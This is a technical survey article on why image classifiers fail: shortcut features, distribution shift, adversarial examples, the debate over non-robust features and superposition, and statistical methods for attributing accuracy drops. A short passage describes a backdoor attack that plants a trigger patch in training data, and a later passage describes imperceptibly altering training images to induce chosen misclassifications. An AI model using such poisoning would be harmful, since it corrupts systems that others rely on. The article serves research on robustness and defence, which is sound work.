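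The clearest case of adversarial vulnerability alone is artificial. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) examines models that classify points by which of two concentric, high-dimensional spheres they lie on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3, with half the points on each sphere. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so the label depends only on distance from the centre, and there is no shortcut feature to learn. Even when a model erred on fewer than one random point in 10 million, most points were very close to an error. This remained true when the search for errors was restricted to the sphere, where moving a point cannot change its correct label.

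High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close to other points. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. The errors are farthest from the other points if they all lie in a single cap. If one point in 10 million is an error, that cap starts about 5.2 standard deviations from the equator, a distance of 0.23. At least half of all points are therefore within about 0.23 of an error, whereas two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

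| Case | Did the data change? | Does the model use a shortcut? | Did anyone search for errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of hypertension | Yes | No | No | Accuracy drops from 100% to 86.3% |
| Signature on every waterbird picture | No | Yes | No | No errors |
| Points on two spheres | No | No | Yes | Almost no errors on random points, but the search finds one near most of them |
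| Photographer stops signing pictures | Yes | Yes | No | Every waterbird gets the wrong label |

A shift can also leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on images from two outside sites. Both sets differed greatly from the original site's images, but performance dropped substantially on only one. Showing that the data changed is therefore not enough to explain a failure.

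### Shortcuts that a shift exposes

Most reported shortcut failures resemble the last row of the table, which combines a shortcut with a shift. Researchers usually discover a shortcut only after the correlation it relies on has changed.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) examined the two conditions separately, using coloured images of handwritten digits. The label indicated whether the digit was 5 or higher, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on the digit was right 75% of the time. The colour matched the label 85% of the time, which made the shortcut the more accurate rule, as in the bird example. One network was trained in the ordinary way and relied on the colour. Another was trained with a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, which should have taught it to ignore colour.

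When the researchers changed how often colour matched the label, the first network's accuracy changed greatly, while the second's hardly changed. Both networks faced the same shift, so the shift alone cannot explain the first network's errors. The shortcut alone cannot explain them either, because the first network did well while the colours still matched. The second network ignored colour, but it still lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers changed how often the digit matched the label.

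An attacker can also create a shortcut. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few images with a small coloured patch to the training data and gives them all the same label. The model learns to associate the patch with that label but behaves normally on other images. The attacker can later put the patch on any input to get that label. This differs from searching for adversarial examples because the attacker changes the training data instead of looking for weaknesses in a finished model.

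### Tests that separate the causes

If a drop in accuracy comes from a changed mix of cases, the old test results can be used to predict it. An engineer weights each old test case by the frequency of its kind in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data, then recalculates the model's accuracy. If the result stays near the old score while the observed accuracy is much lower, the measured change in the mix is not the cause. This method cannot cover kinds of cases that are missing from the old data.

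Re-weighting can mislead when the data look different because of a recording fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will stop subscribing. It compared re-weighting with assuming that the model's F1 score had not changed.

| What changed | Average error if one assumes no change | Average error of re-weighting |
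|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault set the activity of half the users to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Recorded activity fell in both cases, but many users affected by the fault were still active. Re-weighting treated them like users who had stopped listening, who are much more likely to cancel. An engineer therefore has to check how the data were recorded before trusting the estimate. The same caution applies to the procedure for credit-risk models in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which tests for a changed mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to deterioration of the model itself. That remainder could also include a recording fault or the effect of an unmeasured variable.

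Re-weighting does not show which features a model uses. To test a suspected feature, researchers can make pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, such as two copies of an X-ray with different markers in the corner. If the model gives both copies the same answer across many such pairs, the marker is probably not a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes similar tests for music software, in which researchers crop a recording or slightly adjust its tone, changes that should not affect the correct answer.

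Such a test applies only to the feature that someone thought to edit. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, covering the metal tokens would have left plenty of other signs of the hospital. An edit can also leave visible traces or damage the intended feature, so researchers should check whether an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image has the same effect. If editing the feature does change the answers, the test shows that the model uses the feature, but not that this use caused a particular drop in accuracy.

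Some features, such as the scanner used, cannot be edited separately because they affect the whole image. Researchers can instead choose test cases in which the feature no longer predicts the label. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), for a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.78, while a model given only hospital data, such as the scanner and the priority of the request, had an AUC of 0.89. The team then selected patients without fractures who resembled the patients with fractures in more and more ways.

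| How the team selected patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same mix of ages and sexes | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, is no better than guessing. A network that recognised fractures themselves should still have beaten chance, although matching may have made the task harder by leaving patients who were more alike. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the test to a hip-fracture model by William Gale and colleagues, the model's AUC stayed at 0.99. That counts against the same explanation for Gale's model, although Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match in that dataset.

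To test for adversarial vulnerability, researchers compare random alterations with optimised ones of the same size. If random alterations cause about as many errors as optimised ones, the model is sensitive to noise in general. If optimised alterations cause few errors, that counts against adversarial vulnerability only for the chosen threat model, and only if the defence does not merely hide the gradient.

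A large gap between the effects of random and optimised alterations can also mislead, because it shows that errors exist close to ordinary inputs but not that the model encounters them in use. The models in *Adversarial Spheres* would do badly on this test even though they make almost no mistakes on random points. Attributing a real failure to an attack requires evidence that someone altered the inputs, such as a difference between the file a scanner saved and the file the model received.

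Another way to test for a shortcut is to retrain the model on data without the suspected correlation. If the new model makes the same errors, the correlation probably did not cause them. Zech and colleagues ran such an experiment by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) used retraining to study whether models that detect fluid around the lungs rely on a patient's age. In the original data, patients with the condition were about three years older on average. They left out some patients to widen this difference to 11 years in one version of the data and to remove it in another. They also rewarded or penalised each network for predicting age, to vary how much information about age its internal values contained.

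Among networks whose internal values were about equally informative about age, those trained on the version with the wide age difference showed a 47% disparity in performance per decade of age, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the balanced version. The presence of such information inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it for its diagnoses, although researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of a shortcut.

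Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-disease model that was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so it seemed likely that the model was using age as a shortcut. However, changing the amount of age information in the network had no statistically significant effect on the disparity (a correlation of −0.177, $p = 0.07$). The team concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. This evidence is weak, because a similar correlation (−0.224) had counted as a sign of a shortcut in the chest X-ray models.

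A general limitation of retraining is that it produces a different model. Leaving out examples changes the size and makeup of the training data, and balancing one attribute may leave related cues in place. For instance, a model that stops relying on a patient's age might start relying on bone density.

### An invented hospital example

In a hypothetical example, a model diagnoses a lung disease from X-rays, each with one of two scanner markers in the corner. At the hospital that supplied the training data, one marker usually appears on images of sick patients and the other on images of healthy ones. An image "agrees" if its marker is the one that usually accompanies the correct diagnosis at that hospital, and "conflicts" otherwise.

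| | Agreeing images | Conflicting images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 97% | 47% | 92% |
| Share of images at the old hospital | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of images at the new hospital | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The accuracy at the old hospital is $0.9 \times 97 + 0.1 \times 47 = 92\%$. With the new hospital's mix and the same two accuracies, it would be $0.5 \times 97 + 0.5 \times 47 = 72\%$. The observed accuracy at the new hospital is 70%, so the changed mix accounts for 20 of the 22 points lost.

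This calculation alone does not prove that the model uses the marker, since conflicting images might be harder to diagnose for another reason. To check, the engineers swap the markers in copies of the old images. Accuracy rises from 47% to 95% on the images that used to conflict and falls from 97% to 49% on those that used to agree. The marker therefore causes nearly all of the difference between the two groups. If the swap had changed nothing, the mix would still explain 20 points, but the engineers would have to look for another reason why conflicting images are harder.

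The shift moved 40% of the images from one group to the other, and the shortcut created a 50-point gap in accuracy between the groups. The 20 points are the product of these two numbers. If either were zero, the product would be zero, so the 20 points can't meaningfully be divided into a part due to the shift and a part due to the shortcut.

The remaining two points may be due to chance. If the new test has 1,000 images, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The prediction of 72% has a larger margin, about 5 points, because conflicting images make up half of the new mix but an old test of the same size would include only 100 of them.

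Now suppose the engineers also attack the model. Optimised alterations of at most 2/255 per pixel reduce its accuracy to 3% at both hospitals, while random alterations of the same size leave it at 92% and 70%. This vulnerability doesn't explain the 22-point drop between the hospitals, because nobody had optimised alterations to the images that arrived at the new hospital, and the model was just as vulnerable at the old one, where it scored 92%. The vulnerability would still matter if someone had a reason to tamper with X-rays, for example to support a false insurance claim.

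### Attributing a drop to changed distributions

Real data rarely divide into two convenient groups, so statisticians have developed general methods for this kind of calculation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two settings on the cases they have in common. Let $z$ describe a case, for instance by its input features, and let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be its frequencies in the old and new data. The method defines a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to cases common in both:

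$$s(z) \propto \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}$$

If $r_P(z)$ and $r_Q(z)$ are the model's error rates on cases of type $z$ in the old and new data, the total increase in error is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common. The middle term compares the same kinds of cases in both settings, so it measures change in the relationship between cases and outcomes. The last term is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data. The method estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. It also needs labelled examples from both settings and enough overlap between them.

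In the hospital example, let $z$ record whether the marker agrees with the diagnosis, and suppose accuracy in each group is two points lower at the new hospital. The marker then agrees with the diagnosis in 79% of images in the shared distribution, and the three terms are 5.3, 2.0 and 14.7 points. The first and third terms add up to the 20 points due to the changed mix. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between those two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

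The choice of $z$ matters more. Suppose each marker is equally common at both hospitals and $z$ records only which marker an image has. The distribution of $z$ is then the same at both, so the method attributes all 22 points to a changed relationship and none to the mix. Both descriptions are correct, but only the one based on agreement directly identifies the images on which the model fails.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on census data where they knew what had changed. They trained a model to predict employment but withheld education, which differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

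In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or younger, and the method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were over-represented instead, the term for familiar but difficult cases was larger, and re-weighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

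Zhang and colleagues divide the drop more finely. They write the joint distribution as a product of causal mechanisms, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs given age. They then estimate how the model would perform if only some of these mechanisms had changed. Because the effect of one change can depend on which others have already happened, they average over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. For two mechanisms $a$ and $b$, the share of $a$ is

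$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a) + v(a,b) - v(b)\big]$$

where $v$ is the loss of accuracy when only the listed mechanisms change.

Suppose accuracy on agreeing images stays at 97% at the new hospital, while accuracy on conflicting images falls from 47% to 43%. Overall accuracy is again 70%. Changing only the mix lowers overall accuracy by 20 points, while changing only the accuracy on conflicting images lowers it by 0.4 points, because those images make up just 10% of the old data. Both changes together lower it by 22 points. The mix therefore accounts for $\tfrac{1}{2}(20+22-0.4) = 20.8$ points of the drop, and the lower accuracy on conflicting images accounts for 1.2.

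The method assumes that researchers know the causal structure and have observed every variable in it, that the mechanisms can change independently, and that every kind of case in the new data also occurs in the old data. The answer can depend on the causal structure. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the same drop should be attributed to a change in the labels if the labels cause the inputs, but to a change in the inputs if the inputs cause the labels. In general, researchers cannot determine from observational data which is true. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that a statistical description of a shift can be ambiguous about its cause.

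For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error from the midwestern to the southern United States to differences in age. This result was partly a check on the method, because the researchers had removed some older patients from the midwestern data. On tumour images that also appear in the WILDS benchmark, the method attributed most of the drop in performance to changes in the images and little to changes in how the images relate to the labels.

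These methods identify which distributions changed, but not whether the model relied on a shortcut. In the experiment with coloured digits, the method attributed the first network's entire loss to the changed link between colour and label. This reveals a shortcut only because the designers did not want the network to use colour. The methods also compare performance on two datasets without altering the inputs, so they do not measure how the model would perform under attack.

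*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When the annotator changed, differences in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in overlap with the correct outline, and differences in the images for 1.6%. When the imaging centre changed, the figures were 2.6% for annotation and 6.5% for the images. The results varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the average in all four cases.

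*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the few features whose relationship with the label has changed. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions, which engineers can observe before they know the correct labels.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test hypotheses about subgroups, so they don't need a detailed causal graph. Their method first tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost too much accuracy, then searches for a small set of variables that could explain the loss. They applied it to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Accuracy was 6.1% lower at a second hospital, and 15.4% lower in a group that made up 41.8% of that hospital's patients.

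The method flagged the number of emergency visits because both its distribution and its relationship with the outcome had changed. This suggested that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals. Singh and colleagues checked the records, found that the hospitals had extracted it differently, and corrected the extraction. The test then no longer detected a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

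## Are adversarial examples a product of shortcuts?

Shortcuts and adversarial vulnerability can occur separately, but they might often have the same origin. A network that learns whatever predicts the label could pick up patterns that people never notice, and an attacker could then alter those patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known version of this argument and tests it by training networks on images that appear to have the wrong labels.

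### The argument and its definitions

The argument starts from the fact that ordinary training favours any feature that helps to predict the label. Its other premises are that ordinary datasets contain features that predict the label well but that a tiny alteration can reverse, and that standard attacks such as PGD work by reversing them. If all this is true, a network can be vulnerable because it has learned its task well by the only measure training uses. The argument would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Networks trained separately on similar data would learn many of the same fragile features, so an alteration that reverses them would fool all the networks.

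Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted alteration of each input:

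$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but does not satisfy the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. On ordinary data it indicates the right class on average, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one.

In the earlier sensor example, the scaled sum of the 10,000 readings has a usefulness of 0.98. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.02, the worst-case usefulness is 0.59, so the sum is a robust feature. If the limit is 0.1, the worst-case usefulness is −0.98, so the sum is a non-robust feature.

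### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to make a version of CIFAR-10 without non-robust features. They used an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features, to rebuild each training image. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the values in the network's second-to-last layer were close to those for the original image. The rebuilt image kept the original's label. They made a control set in the same way using an ordinary network.

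Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with these results:

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, limit 3/255 | Under attack, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
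| Rebuilt from an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 42%, so the data affect vulnerability. But the gain disappeared at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, where adversarial training still gave 61.6% accuracy. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the last set of images had gone back to using non-robust features. They conclude that a dataset does not determine which features a network uses, because robust features can contain smaller non-robust ones.

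### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether an attack's alterations contain information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then replaced the image's label with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

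In one version, they gave each image a random target. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same wrong target, so that all the dogs might become "cats".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

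Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the harder test because the visible content of each image consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only from visible content would label the dogs in the test set "cats" and score close to zero. The second network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns from the alterations that also hold in ordinary photographs. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second network would have learned that quirk and failed the test.

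Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on the set with fixed targets. Transferred adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on the ordinary test. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared features.

### The exchange in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In one reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was copying the first through the labels. The team agreed that the second network acquires the first one's features, but pointed out that this would help on ordinary test images only if those features actually predicted the class.

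Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed another explanation, that the altered images contain faint traces of robust features. The team illustrated how this could happen with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. The attack raises it by 0.1 in each image, and a network can learn the correct association from this small difference. With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, so the feature is −0.9 after the attack and still indicates the wrong class.

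Goh measured the leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test when trained on the images with random targets. This is a lower bound on the leak, since more complicated robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. When trained on the images with fixed targets, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage may therefore account for a substantial part of the 63.3% scored with random targets, but there is no sign of it in the 43.7% scored with fixed targets. The team replied that they had designed the version with fixed targets to address leakage, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that version's result.

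Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples do not contain useful features. He searched for changes that made one network predict a target class while ten other networks, trained on the same data, still predicted the correct class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255.

| | Standard PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
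|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: test images given the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: test images given the wrong class paired with their visible content | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's alterations fooled the original network almost every time, but a network trained on them learned nothing that helped on the ordinary test. Instead, it learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Even with the standard attack, his network followed the visible content more often than the alterations. With larger alterations measured by $L_2$ length, it followed the alterations more often (33.2% against 27.3%). How much a network learns from the alterations depends on the attack.

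Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing "bugs" such as overfitting would not be enough to remove vulnerability. They also saw Nakkiran's result as further evidence for their account of transfer, because the alterations that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

Nakkiran concluded from the original experiment that an attacker who could imperceptibly alter every training image, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the resulting network confuse classes in a chosen way. By the original figures, the network would give the attacker's chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time.

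### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset, "adversarial squares", to show that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is all white (pixel value 1) or all black (−1), apart from random noise of at most 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can tell white from black even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9.

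Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by only 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

This result requires both the wrong labels and the pixel noise. Without noise, all the white images would be identical, and no network could label some "white" and others "black". The noise makes each image slightly different, so the network can fit a mislabelled image by changing its output sharply nearby. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) supports this mechanism. It finds that, among models that fit their training data perfectly, adversarial error rises with the share of wrong labels, and it offers this as a partial explanation for the vulnerability of models trained on real data.

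Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the squares example shows overfitting can cause vulnerability. But the example does not explain the relabelling results, because a weakness that came only from memorised labels would not help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

### Is the definition too broad?

Nakkiran argues that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every distribution has such features. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every input that can occur and the opposite value on all others. In the squares example, such a feature could be positive for white images and negative for black ones when every pixel is within the range the noise allows, and have the opposite sign otherwise. It predicts the colour perfectly on ordinary data, but an attacker can flip its sign by pushing a single pixel slightly out of range. The definition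 therefore counts it as a useful non-robust feature, although the data contain nothing fragile.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a related flaw by mixing two features. Suppose feature $A$ has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, while feature $B$ is independent noise that an attacker can lower by 5. The scaled sum $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of about 0.57, which falls to about −3 under attack. The sum meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, but all its useful information comes from the robust feature $A$.

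The team conceded that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures cannot explain the result of the relabelling experiment. An attack on the mixture would mainly change $B$, so a new network would learn to associate the almost unchanged $A$ with the wrong label and do badly on the ordinary test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the alterations themselves carry information about the target class, which is a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh and the team agree that nobody has yet found a definition that captures this.

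*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) interprets the experiment geometrically. It proposes that a network's boundary between two classes runs very close to the training images, for instance just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attack pushes a cat image down across the boundary. A new network that learns to label this altered image "guacamole" may place its own boundary just above it, which leaves the original cat on the correct side. The paper presents this as a simpler explanation that does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.

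### How often attacks reverse shared features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting values, then tested the copies on images before and after the images were altered to fool the original network. They divided the change in the copies' average output by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. The resulting score is near 1 if the copies also respond to the altered image as if it belonged to another class, and near 0 if the alteration exploits a peculiarity of the original network, which they call an adversarial bug.

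| Network (CIFAR-10) | Limit per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
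| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

With the smallest limit, most successful attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected the copies. At 8/255, nearly all successful attacks also affected the copies. The table shows only which weakness PGD exploits when it can use either. Bugs still exist at higher limits, and Nakkiran found plenty at 8/255 when he searched for them.

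The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to random changes. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured both kinds in the ways they had used during training. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary examples still received the attacker's target label, compared with 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. Of the latter, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks parameters whose loss stays low under small changes to them, reduced the number of bugs. At a limit of 1/255, accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. However, the average alteration needed to change the features shared with the copies stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The method affected one kind of adversarial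 example and left the other almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the two kinds have different causes.

Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to fall between a pure bug and a pure use of features, and they warn that the score may be unreliable where retrained copies differ a lot. The score also relies on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from predictive features of the data, but networks with the same architecture and training could share weaknesses that have other causes.

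### Interference between overlapping features

One such weakness could come from the way networks store features. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than $n$ features if it lets their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

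$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Features that overlap with feature $j$ interfere with its reading. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them at a strength of 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading, as much as if feature $j$ were present at a strength of 1. The alteration looks like noise to a person because it combines small amounts of many unrelated features.

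In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing how often each one occurred. More overlap generally made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the overlap.

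Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than in ordinary ones, which suggests that features overlap less in the adversarially trained networks. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but they do not show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

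Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more precise predictions. In an artificial task, each input contained separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there were classes. The researchers used the directions the network had learned to calculate the most damaging alteration to an input. The alterations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one, where 1 means the same direction and a random alteration scores about 0. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

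The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When pieces of evidence occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had strong correlations that forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. In CIFAR-10 networks with two units in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues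 conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations, but they attribute fragility to different causes. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the permitted alterations. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because an attack contains interfering combinations of useful features. The transfer results also complicate Crawford and colleagues' measurements. If retrained copies have similar overlaps, an attack that exploits interference will affect them all and be counted as using predictive features.

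Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer another explanation, based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimate that for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. If the set for "cat" extends in nearly every dimension, every picture of a dog is close to some image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts, but training for robustness might cause both sides of this correlation. The explanation also does not show by itself why a new network can learn real classes from the alterations.

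### Do non-robust features count as shortcuts?

Geirhos and colleagues give high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people as an example of subtle shortcut features, so they would count at least some non-robust features as shortcuts. But their definition also requires a shortcut to fail on out-of-distribution tests.

The test images in the relabelling experiments came from the same distribution as the original training images, so the experiments show only that non-robust features help on the i.i.d. test, not that they fail on other data. A rule that recognises cows by grass, a usual example of a shortcut, fails when someone photographs a cow on a beach, but a non-robust feature might keep predicting the label in every new photograph and fail only when someone deliberately reverses it.

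Treating every non-robust feature as a shortcut would remove the distinction between using the wrong evidence and using the right evidence in a way that an attacker can exploit. If an attack counts as an out-of-distribution test, a rule that relies on non-robust features fails it almost by definition, which would make the rule a shortcut. The sum of the sensor readings would then be a shortcut too, although it relies only on intended features.

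Some non-robust features in photographs also seem to be parts of the features a network is meant to use. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish artefacts of a dataset from small patterns that belong to the object, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on relabelled images with fixed targets, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the networks had learned only artefacts, they should have scored below chance, because training had paired robust features with the wrong labels. They scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but both results suggest that some non-robust features respond to the same patterns as robust ones.

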